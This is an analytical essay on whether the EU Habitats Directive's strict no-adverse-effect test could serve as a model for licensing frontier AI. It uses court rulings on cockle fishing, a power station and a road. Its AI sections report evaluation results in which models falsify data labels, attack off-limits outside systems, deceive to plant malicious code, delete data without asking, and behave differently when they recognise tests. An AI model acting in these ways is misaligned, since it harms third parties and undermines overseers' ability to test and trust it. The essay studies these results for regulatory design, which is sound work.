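# The EU Habitats Directive's no-adverse-effect test as a model for approving frontier AI

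## How the habitats test works and why it is relevant to AI

The Habitats Directive is a 1992 European Union law on conserving natural habitats and wild animals and plants. Together with the older Birds Directive, it is the legal basis of Natura 2000, a network of protected areas across the EU. In 2017 the network had more than 27,500 sites, covering over 18 percent of the EU's land and about 395,000 square kilometres of sea. People farm, fish, build and dredge in and around many of these sites, and Article 6 of the Directive sets limits on these activities.

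The rule relevant to AI is in Article 6(3) of the Directive. Before a public authority approves a project that might damage a protected site, it must establish that the project will not do so. If it still has doubts at the end of its inquiry, it must refuse, unless it can meet the conditions of a narrow exception. Courts have spent more than twenty years interpreting this rule in cases about cockle boats, road schemes, dairy farms and nuclear reactors. Governments now face a similar question about the most powerful AI models.

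### The steps of Article 6

Member states propose sites that host the habitats and species in the Directive's annexes, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopts the EU-wide list. Once a site is on that list, the safeguards against harmful projects apply to it, and the state has at most six years to designate it as a special area of conservation. Bird sites are designated through a different process but receive the same safeguards. *Managing Natura 2000 sites* (2019), the Commission's guidance in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains the procedure to national authorities. The guidance is not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Directive, but it collects the Court's rulings up to its publication.

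Each site also needs conservation objectives, the written aims against which authorities later judge effects. In one of the Commission's examples, the objective for a grassland in poor condition might be to bring it up to excellent condition within ten years. For a raised bog already in excellent condition, it might be to keep it that way. Every later step in the procedure refers back to these objectives, so a project that spoils the view across a marsh but leaves its protected birds and plants alone does no harm in the legal sense. Where a state has not yet written any objectives, the assessor has to assume at least that nothing may fall below its current condition.

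The Directive also gives states two continuing duties. Under Article 6(1), they must take the conservation measures that the habitats and species need, though they can choose the means. Under Article 6(2), they must prevent habitats from deteriorating and species from suffering significant disturbance. This second duty applies at all times, whether or not anyone has asked for a permit, and covers even a project that an authority properly approved but that later turns out to do damage.

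Article 6(3) applies when somebody proposes a "plan or project". The Commission reads this phrase broadly, to include dredging, more intensive farming and land-use plans as well as construction. Conservation work on the site itself is exempt.

The authority first screens the project by asking whether it is "likely to have a significant effect" on the site. The Court has set a lower threshold than the word "likely" suggests, requiring a full study unless the authority can rule out a significant effect on the basis of objective information. The Court has also ruled that a state cannot exempt whole categories of activity, or skip the study just because a project is small or lies far outside the site's boundary. When screening, the authority also cannot take into account measures that the developer promises to take to reduce the harm. Whether an effect is significant depends on the site. Losing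 a hundred square metres could be serious where a rare orchid grows but trivial on a large steppe.

The authority must also consider cumulative effects, or in the Directive's words, effects "in combination with other plans or projects". The Commission counts projects that are complete, approved but unfinished, or awaiting a decision on an application. They can be of different kinds. A motorway might do no harm on its own but a good deal of harm next to a housing development that already has a permit.

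If screening leaves doubt, the next step is the appropriate assessment, a scientific study of the project's effects on this particular site in view of its conservation objectives. The assessors examine each element of the project and each protected habitat and species, and then how the elements interact. For example, wind turbines alone may kill few birds, but turbines and new power lines together may kill too many. The European Commission's *Assessment of plans and projects in relation to Natura 2000 sites* (2021) says the findings must be complete, precise and definitive. A general description and a quick review of old data are not enough. The study must come before the decision, and the authority cannot add to it afterwards to justify an approval. Protective measures count at this stage, provided that the developer describes in detail how they work, who will carry them out and when, and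 how they will be checked.

The authorities then apply the no-adverse-effect test. The European Union's *Council Directive 92/43/EEC* (1992) allows them to agree to a plan or project "only after having ascertained that it will not ..." the site's integrity. Integrity means the lasting preservation of the characteristics for which the state protected the site. A plan or project fails the test if it would significantly harm even one protected habitat or species. Since its *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004* on cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, the Court has required the authorities to be sure enough that no reasonable scientific doubt remains.

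A project that fails the test may still go ahead under the override in Article 6(4). The authority must show first that no alternative solution exists, and then that imperative reasons of overriding public interest require the project. The alternatives include not building at all, and the authority cannot choose between them on cost alone. The state must then take all the compensatory measures needed to keep the network as a whole coherent. The Court has accepted that drinking water and irrigation can in principle qualify as overriding interests, but it rejected the mere construction of infrastructure for a management centre. If a project would harm habitats or species that the Directive ranks as priorities, only human health, public safety or major environmental benefits count, unless the Commission has first given an opinion on some other reason.

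An authority may refuse a project even if it meets every condition for the override. The override also cannot replace the appropriate assessment, because damage must be identified before anyone can weigh it or compensate for it.

### Whom the rule binds

Under Article 6(3), "the competent national authorities" must ascertain that a project will do no harm, although people often summarise the article as requiring the developer to prove this. The authority may be a ministry, a province, a town council or, occasionally, a parliament, which is not exempt from this requirement.

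In practice the applicant carries the burden of proof. The authority can require the applicant to supply all the necessary studies and refuses approval if doubt remains, so every gap in the evidence counts against the applicant. The Commission likewise concludes in the Official Journal of the European Union that the onus is on showing that there will be no adverse effects.

Because the duty falls on the authority, an approval that rests on weak evidence is itself unlawful, and recognised environmental organisations can challenge it in court. Several of the rulings that gave the test its force began as such challenges. If an AI law only required developers to make sure that their own products were safe, a court could hold a developer to account, but there might be no official decision to challenge before release.

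### The difference from an environmental impact assessment

The more familiar tool is the environmental impact assessment, which a separate EU directive requires for certain listed kinds of project. The developer supplies information about a wide range of effects, including those on population and human health, biodiversity, water, air, climate, landscape and cultural heritage. The authority consults the public, takes the results into account and gives its reasons. It may then approve a project that it knows will do damage. The Court has said explicitly that the rules on impact assessment govern how the authority deliberates but do not bind its decision, whereas Article 6(3) does. An impact assessment therefore cannot replace an appropriate assessment, even when the developer puts both in the same report.

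So the habitats test considers a much narrower set of effects, but its consequences are much stricter. These two features probably depend on each other, because legislators can accept something close to a veto when they have first specified what it protects. A rule that forbade any adverse effect on health, air, climate or landscape would stop almost every project in Europe.

The same contrast helps sort proposals about AI. A law that requires a developer to publish a risk assessment before release, however thorough, resembles the environmental impact assessment. A law modelled on Article 6(3) would forbid release until an authority had ascertained that a defined harm would not occur.

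The EU's own legislators are reconsidering the rule, which matters to anyone thinking of copying it. The Directive's most recent amendment, recorded in the legal database of the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, dates from June 2025 and concerned only the protection status of the wolf. The Commission has since opened a public consultation as part of a "stress test" of both nature directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nature protection laws face stress test amid drive for simplification*. On 4 November 2026 it added a review of both directives to its plans for 2027, according to *EU Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition*, a press release from ClientEarth, which campaigns against any revision. Three weeks later the European Parliament voted for a text that would loosen EU nature protection, as Johansson (2026) reported in *EU-parlamentet röstade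 för uppluckring av naturskyddet*. Votemap.eu's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*, a weaker source because it is AI-generated, gives the vote as 367 to 268, with negotiations between Parliament and the member states still to come.

### Nitrogen deposition

Much of the litigation that tested Article 6 hardest concerns nitrogen. Manure and fertiliser give off ammonia, while engines, ships, power stations and factories give off nitrogen oxides. The wind can carry both a few kilometres or across borders before they settle on soil and plants or come down with the rain. This nitrogen deposition acts as a fertiliser, which harms heaths, bogs and dunes because their characteristic plants depend on poor soil. Grasses overgrow these plants, and the soil also becomes more acid. Ecologists therefore give each type of habitat a critical load, the level of deposition above which they cannot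 exclude damage. The Dutch measure it in mol per hectare per year, and one mol is about 14 grams of nitrogen. Suppose a habitat has a critical load of 1,000 mol, or 14 kilograms, and a thousand farms, roads and boilers each add half a mol. Each contributes 7 grams per hectare per year, a twentieth of one percent of the critical load, which is too little for an ecologist to detect in the field. Together they use up half the critical load. Granting all thousand permits could ruin the site, even though refusing any one of them would make no visible difference. This is why the words "in combination" matter so much in the nitrogen cases.

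### The decision to release a model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. A developer deploys a model by opening it to the public, selling access to other firms, or publishing its files for anyone to download, which cannot be undone. Before deployment, somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough, and the evidence is always incomplete. Testers can try only a small sample of what users will ask, and they may miss abilities that a determined user will later draw out. The model may also behave differently in a test than it does in use. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) already lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the recent shocks to the Union, alongside drought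 and wildfires. But delaying deployment also postpones whatever good the model would have done. A rule for the decision therefore has to settle who makes it and whether doubt counts for or against deployment.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to copy Article 6 for approving frontier AI, so the analogy is this report's own. The habitats cases concerned cockles and heather, and any application of the rulings to AI is inference. Four elements of the test need to be tried out on AI: the burden of proof, the object protected, cumulative effects and the override.

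The burden of proof looks like the easiest part of the test to transfer to AI, at least on paper. Under Article 6(3), authorities must refuse a project when the science is too incomplete to rule out harm to the protected site. A legislature could place an AI regulator under the same duty to ascertain the absence of harm, so that a developer that failed to dispel the doubt would not get a permit. It is much less clear whether any developer could dispel it.

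The analogy is probably weakest on what the test protects. A nature site has a mapped boundary, a list of species and, if the state has done its job, written objectives, all set before anyone applies. People can use a model anywhere, so there is no site to protect. Legislators would first have to name what the model must not harm (the control systems of power grids, say, or the practical obstacles that keep amateurs from making a pathogen) and then define what it would mean for that thing to stay intact. Without those definitions, a no-adverse-effect test would forbid every model, since any technology with millions of users harms somebody.

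The risks from different AI models may accumulate as nitrogen deposition does, but they have no common unit, whereas deposition can be added up in mol. Each new model may add only a little to what earlier models already make possible, so a regulator that looked at one release at a time might never find a reason to refuse.

A government may well want a model that has failed the test, perhaps for defence or medical research. Under an override like Article 6(4), it would have to admit the failure, show that no safer alternative would serve, and compensate for the damage. If a project damages a marsh, the state can at least try to create another, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a model that had helped somebody attack a hospital's computers.

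## The Wadden Sea cockle fishery and the standard of proof

The Wadden Sea is a shallow tidal sea along the north coast of the Netherlands, where oystercatchers and eider ducks feed on shellfish. In 1999 and 2000, the Dutch Secretary of State for agriculture and fisheries licensed a producers' cooperative to harvest cockles there by machine from mid-August to late November. Two conservation associations objected that the dredging permanently damaged the seabed and took food from the birds. When the Secretary of State rejected their complaints, they sued in the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), which referred five questions to the Court of Justice.

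To protect the birds, the Dutch government had permanently closed some areas to cockle fishing. When shellfish were scarce, it also reserved enough cockles and mussels to meet 60 percent of the birds' average food needs, assuming they could get the rest from other clams and shore crabs. Its policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt, but only where the best information left "obvious doubt" about harm. Most of the available studies did not clearly show significant damage. So the judges had to decide what an authority may do when the science is inconclusive, as it usually is for a new AI model.

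### Why a renewed licence counted as a new project

In *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), usually called the Waddenzee judgment, the European Court of Justice held that each application for a yearly fishing licence could count as a separate project, however long the fishery had existed, because each licence required officials to reconsider whether and where the fishing could go on. The Court took the meaning of "project" from the directive on environmental impact assessment, whose definition includes interventions in natural surroundings such as mining. It rejected the Secretary of State's argument that only the general duty to prevent deterioration applied because the fishery had gone on for years without growing.

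A similar rule for AI would cover updates and renewals as well as first releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new model, dates from 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version, followed less than eleven weeks later. A regulator that followed the cockle ruling would assess the later version as a new project. If licences ran for a year, it would also reassess the earlier version using whatever had been learned about it since. A licence with no expiry date would not trigger that reassessment.

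### Two thresholds

In this judgment the Court set the low threshold for screening, under which any doubt about a significant effect calls for an appropriate assessment. The threshold for approval is much higher. The Raad van State had asked whether an authority could allow the fishing if there was no obvious doubt that it was harmless, or only if there was no doubt at all. The Court required that no reasonable scientific doubt remain, which is close to the second option. It added that a less stringent criterion could not protect the sites as effectively. Studies that merely failed to show damage might have satisfied the Dutch policy, but they do not satisfy this test, because a study can miss damage if it is too small or too short.

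Much then depends on what counts as a "reasonable" doubt. Sobotta (2019), in *The role of science in environmental adjudication*, considers a doubt reasonable if it is a plausible reading of the scientific evidence and more than a bare hypothesis. This is a personal view but an informed one, since Sobotta was legal secretary to the Advocate General who had advised the Court in the cockle case. EU courts normally defer to the responsible authority's scientific judgements unless it has made a manifest error, but Sobotta reads Article 6(3) as leaving the authority very little discretion.

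Sobotta applies this to a hypothetical groundwater plant near a protected site. The predictions of the developer's computer model are least certain at the edges of the area, where there are some small, sensitive wetlands. The authority grants the permit anyway, with conditions meant to curb the harm. Sobotta thinks the permit is probably unlawful, because an abstract duty to curb harm does not remove the doubt about whether harm will occur. Safety tests of AI models are similarly weak on rare, ingenious requests, which probably include the worst misuse.

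The Netherlands had not yet written Article 6(3) into its own law when the case began. The Court held that Dutch judges could still check whether the authority had stayed within the article's limits. If a legislature copied the wording for AI but left courts to defer to the regulator in the usual way, the rule would be much weaker.

### The fish ladder at Moorburg

In September 2008 German authorities approved a coal-fired power station at Moorburg, in the port of Hamburg. The plant would draw its cooling water from the Elbe and kill some of the salmon and lampreys that swim past it to protected sites upstream. The developer's assessment still found the plant compatible with the conservation objectives, according to *European Commission v. Federal Republic of Germany*, a case summary by ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers. That finding relied partly on a fish ladder, a stepped channel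 that helps fish past an obstacle. According to a notice on the case held by UBA, the German environment agency, the ladder was for a weir 30 kilometres from the plant and would not save any fish at the water intake. Presumably the extra fish that got over the weir were meant to make up for those the plant killed.

The Court ruled against Germany in April 2017. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU rules against Germany in Habitats case*, a note from a set of English barristers, quotes the decisive passages. According to the assessment, only several years of monitoring could confirm whether the fish ladder worked. Germany produced data from 2011 to 2014, but the Court would not rely on them because no reasonable doubt may remain on the day of the approval. The monitoring programme did not help either, because some of the counts might come from times when the plant was not using its continuous cooling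 system, and they covered only the fish that made it up the ladder.

The Court also faulted Germany for not assessing Moorburg together with an existing pumped-storage power station near the weir. The station's age did not justify leaving it out, even though it dated from 1958, long before the Directive. Germany was entitled, however, to ignore a proposed hydroelectric plant, because the applicant had no right to use the water or the land and could not have obtained a permit.

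An AI developer would be in Moorburg's position if it released a model with a new filter against misuse and promised to monitor how well the filter worked. Good results two years later would not justify the original approval. The developer would also have to measure the dangerous requests that the filter misses, because a count of those it blocks, like a count of the fish on the ladder, leaves out the cases that matter most.

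Some AI safeguards would fare better under this standard of proof than the ladder did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the model's potential for biological misuse. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November 2026, four days before the release. The evidence covers only one benchmark, but it comes from a direct test of the safeguard and was available before the decision. Germany could not produce such evidence for the ladder.

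### The complaint about new technology

Nobody has years of data on a machine that has not been installed. Natsouli's 2021 master's thesis, *The clash between biodiversity protection and renewable energy development*, argues that the standard of proof may therefore be unrealistic for new kinds of renewable energy, especially at sea. The standard can also have a perverse result. A small experimental project that would probably do little harm fails the no-adverse-effect test for lack of data and is not important enough to qualify for the override, while a large project with potentially extensive effects can fail the same test and still go ahead in the public interest. Natsouli would give small projects priority where the effects are uncertain, then require continuous monitoring and adjust the protective measures as data come in.

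A defender of the test can reply that inexperience is a good reason for doubt. If authorities relaxed the standard for new technology, the least understood machines would be the easiest to approve. Natsouli's remedy also conflicts, at least in part, with the Moorburg ruling, because monitoring after approval cannot replace proof before it. Small projects could still come first if each was small enough, or far enough from anything sensitive, for the developer to prove it harmless. But the authority could not approve a risky pilot to learn what its effects would be.

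AI developers can start small more easily than builders of tidal turbines. They can open a model to a few hundred vetted users, keep it off the internet and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as long as they have not published its files. But the perverse result could easily recur. A small firm's unusual model might fail for lack of evidence and have no claim to overriding public interest, while a leading company's far more dangerous model is approved on grounds of national defence.

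### What a developer would submit

An AI developer would naturally submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The developer starts with a claim, such as that the model will not enable an untrained person to make a pathogen, and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can check. The developer can argue that the model is incapable of the harm, or that it is capable but safeguards or its trained behaviour will reliably prevent the harm.

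Dangerous-capability evaluations provide the evidence for the argument from incapacity. Testers usually switch off the safeguards and see how far the model gets with a harmful task or a harmless substitute for one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and tested whether models could find an attack path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on that test, and the institute announced that both models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*), although the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that its best models are unable to attack computer networks. Its case there has to rest on safeguards and trained behaviour,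 for which the fish ladder is the relevant precedent.

The evidence on biology is more indirect. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Testers have good reasons to use harmless substitutes, but inferring from them what the model could do with a pathogen is open to doubt. OpenAI's practice already resembles the habitats test in one respect. When a model refuses a task in these evaluations, the company counts the refusal as a success, to get a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in that model's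 scores.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, outlines the rest of the company's approach, which includes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Alignment here means that the model acts within the limits its developers and users intend.

A regulator applying Article 6(3) would have trouble with evidence that compares a new model with an older one. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had earlier given to AI models. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 73 results from the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. This is evidence of progress, as OpenAI says, but a developer does not pass Article 6(3) by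 doing half as much damage as before. If the legislature had defined harm as this kind of misbehaviour, the 34 flags would count against approval unless OpenAI could show good reason to discount them.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose the tests had found no failures. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and the testers run *n* independent tests that resemble real use, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound close to 3/*n*, so after 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000.

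A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses. That rate is an upper bound, so the true number may be zero, but the tests alone cannot rule out 300,000. Testers would need about three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion. How much this matters depends on the harm, since society can tolerate 300,000 rude replies but not 300,000 usable recipes for a pathogen.

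This calculation favours the developer, because real tests are not independent of one another or a fair sample of real use. Malicious users look for inputs that make the model fail and share them. The failure rate can also change greatly with the wording of a task. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to the model's card. When the prompts explained the harm that false labels would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. A developer that had run only the second version could have reported no falsifications and an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000, less than a tenth of the rate Apollo observed in the first.

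The results of tests for unauthorised hacking conflict even more sharply. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult hacking exercises and placed easier, off-limits targets nearby. Astra never attacked them, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. The card warns that this zero "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. AISI then ran a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after outside targets, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that Astra did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of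 OpenAI's result.

### Models that recognise tests

The arithmetic also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers mostly detect this by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

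The trend has continued. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, thinks it safe to assume that later models in the series will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. That assumption goes further than the published figures, but the figures miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has.

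GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol does not seem to depend on awareness of being tested, or at least not on the kind that the model writes down. When OpenAI compared the two models only on coding tasks where neither had remarked on being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it had correctly concluded that they were not real. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers overstepped their limits after wrongly concluding that real systems were simulated.

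Under an ordinary balancing test, a regulator could weigh all this and reach a judgement. The Waddenzee standard allows much less discretion. Sobotta asks whether the doubt is a plausible reading of the evidence. The suspicion that a model behaves better when it recognises a test clearly meets that criterion, because developers raise it in their own reports. No number of further tests of the same kind would remove this doubt. At present, therefore, behavioural testing alone probably cannot rule out reasonable doubt about what a frontier model will do once people are using it.

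### Whether the standard amounts to a ban

Critics of such a rule for AI can object that nobody can prove a general-purpose tool will never do harm. A regulator that demanded literal proof would have to refuse every model, and a legislature that wanted this result should openly vote for a ban.

However, the Court asks only whether reasonable scientific doubt remains about a harm the law has already defined, and does not require literal proof. If the harm were defined narrowly, which is hard to do, most models would pass easily. For example, if a small model cannot complete the first steps of making a pathogen, even with its safeguards off and experts helping it, any remaining doubt is hypothetical.

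The most capable models would find the standard harder to meet. Suppose the regulator defined the harm as a model attacking outside computer systems without permission. GPT-6 Astra did this in AISI's simulations, and AISI reports that other AI systems have done it to real targets during tests. On the published evidence, a regulator following the cockle ruling would have had to refuse GPT-6 Astra, at least for uses that give it open access to the internet. The critics are right that the standard would in effect ban models like this one, though a developer could end the ban by producing better evidence or narrowing the stated use. A model with no network connection cannot attack outside systems however it behaves, and an inspector can check for a connection far more reliably than they can predict how a model will behave. Other cooling methods may have offered Moorburg a similar solution, but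 the Commission complained that Germany had never assessed them.

There are still good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They have the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. If a regulator had to prove danger before it could refuse approval, a developer would gain by not looking closely for it. Meeting the burden is also expensive, and the largest companies can afford it most easily.

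A less obvious difficulty is that refusing a new AI model leaves older, possibly worse ones in use, whereas refusing a cockle licence protects the birds' food. If a regulator had refused GPT-6 Astra, people would have gone on using GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks under default settings, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised purchases, leaked data or caused other unintended outcomes 8 percent of the time, against 3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The ruling on renewed licences partly addresses this. If every model's licence expired after a year, GPT-5.6 Sol would soon have to pass the same test, and a regulator could not keep the worse model on the market merely because it had arrived first.

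## The Galway bypass and the definition of harm

Everyone knew what a proposed road in Galway, on Ireland's west coast, would do, but the parties disagreed about whether it counted as harm. In the cases about cockles and the Moorburg power station, the dispute was over what would happen to the wildlife.

The Irish planning board, An Bord Pleanála, approved the Galway bypass in November 2008. Part of the road would cross the protected site at Lough Corrib, which has 14 listed habitats. One of these, limestone pavement, is a priority habitat, meaning it is in danger of disappearing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Peter Sweetman and Others v An Bord Pleanála* (2013), the road would permanently destroy about 1.47 hectares of the pavement. That was 1.7 percent of the 85 hectares of pavement in the surrounding sub-area, or 0.5 percent of the 270 hectares in the whole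 site. The board admitted a "localised severe impact" but concluded that the road would not harm the site's integrity.

Peter Sweetman challenged the road's approval in the Irish High Court and lost. *The Appropriate Assessment Process and the Concept of Ecological ‘Integrity’* (McIntyre, 2013) reports that the judge thought that Article 6(3) left room for very small losses and called for a "more graduated" approach in keeping with proportionality. Sweetman appealed to the Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice what integrity meant. The Irish government then took Sweetman's side against its own planning board, while the British government supported the board.

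### Why half a percent was too much

The Court began with the purpose of Article 6, which is to keep habitats at a "favourable conservation status" or restore them to it. Under the Directive's definition, a habitat has that status only if, among other things, its area is stable or growing. The Court inferred that a site keeps its integrity only if the characteristics that justified its protection last. Lough Corrib was on the list partly because of its irreplaceable limestone pavement. A project that would cause the lasting and irreparable loss of any part of such a habitat, whatever the percentage, therefore harms the site's integrity. The board could approve the road only under the override.

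The Court's ruling covers only priority habitats. The European Commission's *Guidance on Natura 2000 and fishing* (2025) extends the same reasoning to other protected habitats, but it is not binding. Advocate General Sharpston, who advised the Court, thought that a temporary loss would not harm a site's integrity if it could be fully undone, and left open the cases between that and permanent loss.

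McIntyre regards the ruling as a policy choice that ignored ecological science. The Court did not use the Commission's 2002 checklist for judging integrity, which covered fragmentation, diversity and the balance between key species. The High Court had described a site with high integrity as one that can repair and renew itself with little outside management. By that measure, Lough Corrib could probably lose half a percent of its pavement and keep its integrity. McIntyre also warned that such a strict reading might lead governments to use the override more often or to weaken the law. The EU's current review of its nature laws is weak evidence for this prediction because it comes thirteen years after the ruling.

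The scientific criticism seems fair, but under a percentage rule small losses could add up, as small amounts of nitrogen do. A hundred such roads would destroy more than half of the pavement without any authority having approved a significant loss.

### What the judges had to work with

The Court could reach a clear answer because the site had a mapped boundary, the habitat was on a list, and a surveyor could measure the loss in hectares. It had less information about the site's objectives. The Irish parks and wildlife service's detailed objectives for Lough Corrib (NPWS, 2017) are marked as version 1 and came four years after the judgment. The Court inferred the objective from the reason for listing the site. So a court can manage without detailed objectives if someone had already recorded what the protection was for.

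The board approved the road three weeks before the Commission formally listed the enlarged site, and the local councils argued that Article 6(3) therefore did not apply. The Court rejected this argument because Ireland had already proposed the enlargement and its own law had given the area equivalent protection since December 2006. A legislature drawing up a list of protected objects for AI could expect developers to rush out models before the list was final. It could prevent this in the same way, by protecting each object from the day it is proposed.

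### Three things an AI law could protect

An AI law would need to define what it protects in place of the limestone. Three candidates are the security of critical infrastructure, the barriers to making biological weapons, and people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems. The European Commission recommends that objectives for habitats set targets for specific attributes. The AI objectives below are meant to do the same, and all their figures are invented.

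Infrastructure is the easiest of the three to define. The law could list the power stations, waterworks and hospitals it covers, with the objective that they stay at least as hard to break into as on the day it took effect. To measure this, the regulator could have professional testers attack copies of the control systems at a fixed sample of sites, with and without the new model. If testers get into 6 of 50 systems without the model and 15 with it, the loss of security is almost as clear as a loss of hectares. The legislature could allow no increase in successful break-ins. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network is a step towards such a test, although it simulates a company rather than a power station. This damage can also often be undone, because an operator who learns of a weakness can repair it, perhaps with the same model's help. Sharpston's category of temporary loss might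 then cover a model whose developer gave operators enough time to make repairs before release.

For biological weapons, the objective might be that the model makes it no easier for an untrained person to produce a dangerous pathogen. A regulator could recruit novices for a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and let half of them use the model. Suppose that 4 out of 100 succeed without it and 9 out of 100 succeed with it. The difference is five percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about minus 2 to plus 12. The model might therefore give no help at all, or it might triple the success rate. Under the cockle standard, that doubt would count against the developer.

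A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the regulator would still not know how much help is too much. Ecologists can set a critical load for a heath because they can study heaths under different amounts of nitrogen. Biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can say what rate of novice success would make one likely. The legislature could avoid this problem by following the Galway ruling and forbidding any lasting loss. The ruling fits best here because once know-how has spread, or a developer has published a model's files, no authority can restore the barrier, just as nobody can restore the limestone pavement. But a ban on any lasting loss might exclude every model that is good at biology, including those that would help to develop vaccines.

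The technical side of human control is fairly easy to measure. The objective could be that operators can stop any deployed system within a minute, and inspectors could check this in unannounced drills. The limit here could reasonably be a 100 percent success rate, although a model that recognises a drill may behave better than it would in a real emergency.

Control also depends on whether anybody could accept the consequences of switching the system off. A hospital may have a working off switch for the system that schedules its operations but no staff left who can do the scheduling by hand. Inspectors could make the hospital run without the system for a day and count the operations it completes, but there is no obvious way to combine one hospital's count with the results from a bank or a port. Dependence also grows through decisions customers make long after release, so a regulator would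 have little to measure on the day of approval.

### Lasting damage and single disasters

Some AI laws and bills define the worst harms by the number of deaths or the amount of damage that one incident causes. The integrity test instead defines harm by the condition in which a project leaves the site. Each definition excludes some harms that the other includes.

Suppose an attacker uses a model to help cut off a city's electricity for two days in winter, and forty people die. Engineers restore the supply and fix the vulnerability the attacker used. The grid is now in the same condition as before, or slightly better, so on a strict reading its integrity is unharmed. Conservation law accepts this reasoning for animal deaths, but no legislature would accept it for human ones. When the European Commission discusses loggerhead turtles that drown in fishing nets, it asks whether the deaths threaten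 the population or the site's objectives, and a single turtle's death is not enough to decide that.

A test based on single incidents has the opposite weakness of missing gradual harm, as Ireland's peat bogs show. People cut peat from small plots and drain the bog to reach it. The water table falls, and the peat cracks and decomposes. In the roughly ten years to about 2008, Ireland lost a significant area of active raised bog without a disaster. The Commission eventually sued, and in June Kokott (2026) advised the Court in *European Commission v Ireland*. In Kokott's view, the continuing duty to prevent deterioration gives the same level of protection as the test for new projects. If no assessment has ruled out harm, the Commission only has to show a risk that peat cutting will cause it. The opinion does not bind the Court.

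Dependence on AI could grow in the same way. No single contract would leave a country unable to switch off its AI systems, and a law triggered only by an incident of a certain size might never apply. The same is true of biological know-how if each new model makes the work slightly easier. A test of lasting condition has a practical advantage here because a regulator can measure each year how well novices do this work, while an attack may come once in decades or never.

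Both approaches can fail when a system absorbs pressure for a long time and then changes suddenly. In the European Commission's example, fishing removes the predators of sea urchins, so the urchins multiply and can turn a kelp forest into almost bare seabed. An inspector who measured only the area of kelp might see little wrong until late. For AI, indicators such as outages or successful attacks could also appear late, so tests of the barriers themselves would be more useful.

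A law could apply both tests and refuse a model that failed either. It would probably have to apply both for infrastructure, because much of the damage there can be repaired but many people could die.

### Whether society can have a baseline

The most serious objection to this model is that societies differ from protected sites. Almost nobody wants the limestone at Lough Corrib to change, but societies change constantly, often on purpose, and their members disagree about which earlier condition was the right one. A rule that kept bank security at its 1990 level would have prevented online banking, which gave thieves a new way to steal but which most customers would not give up.

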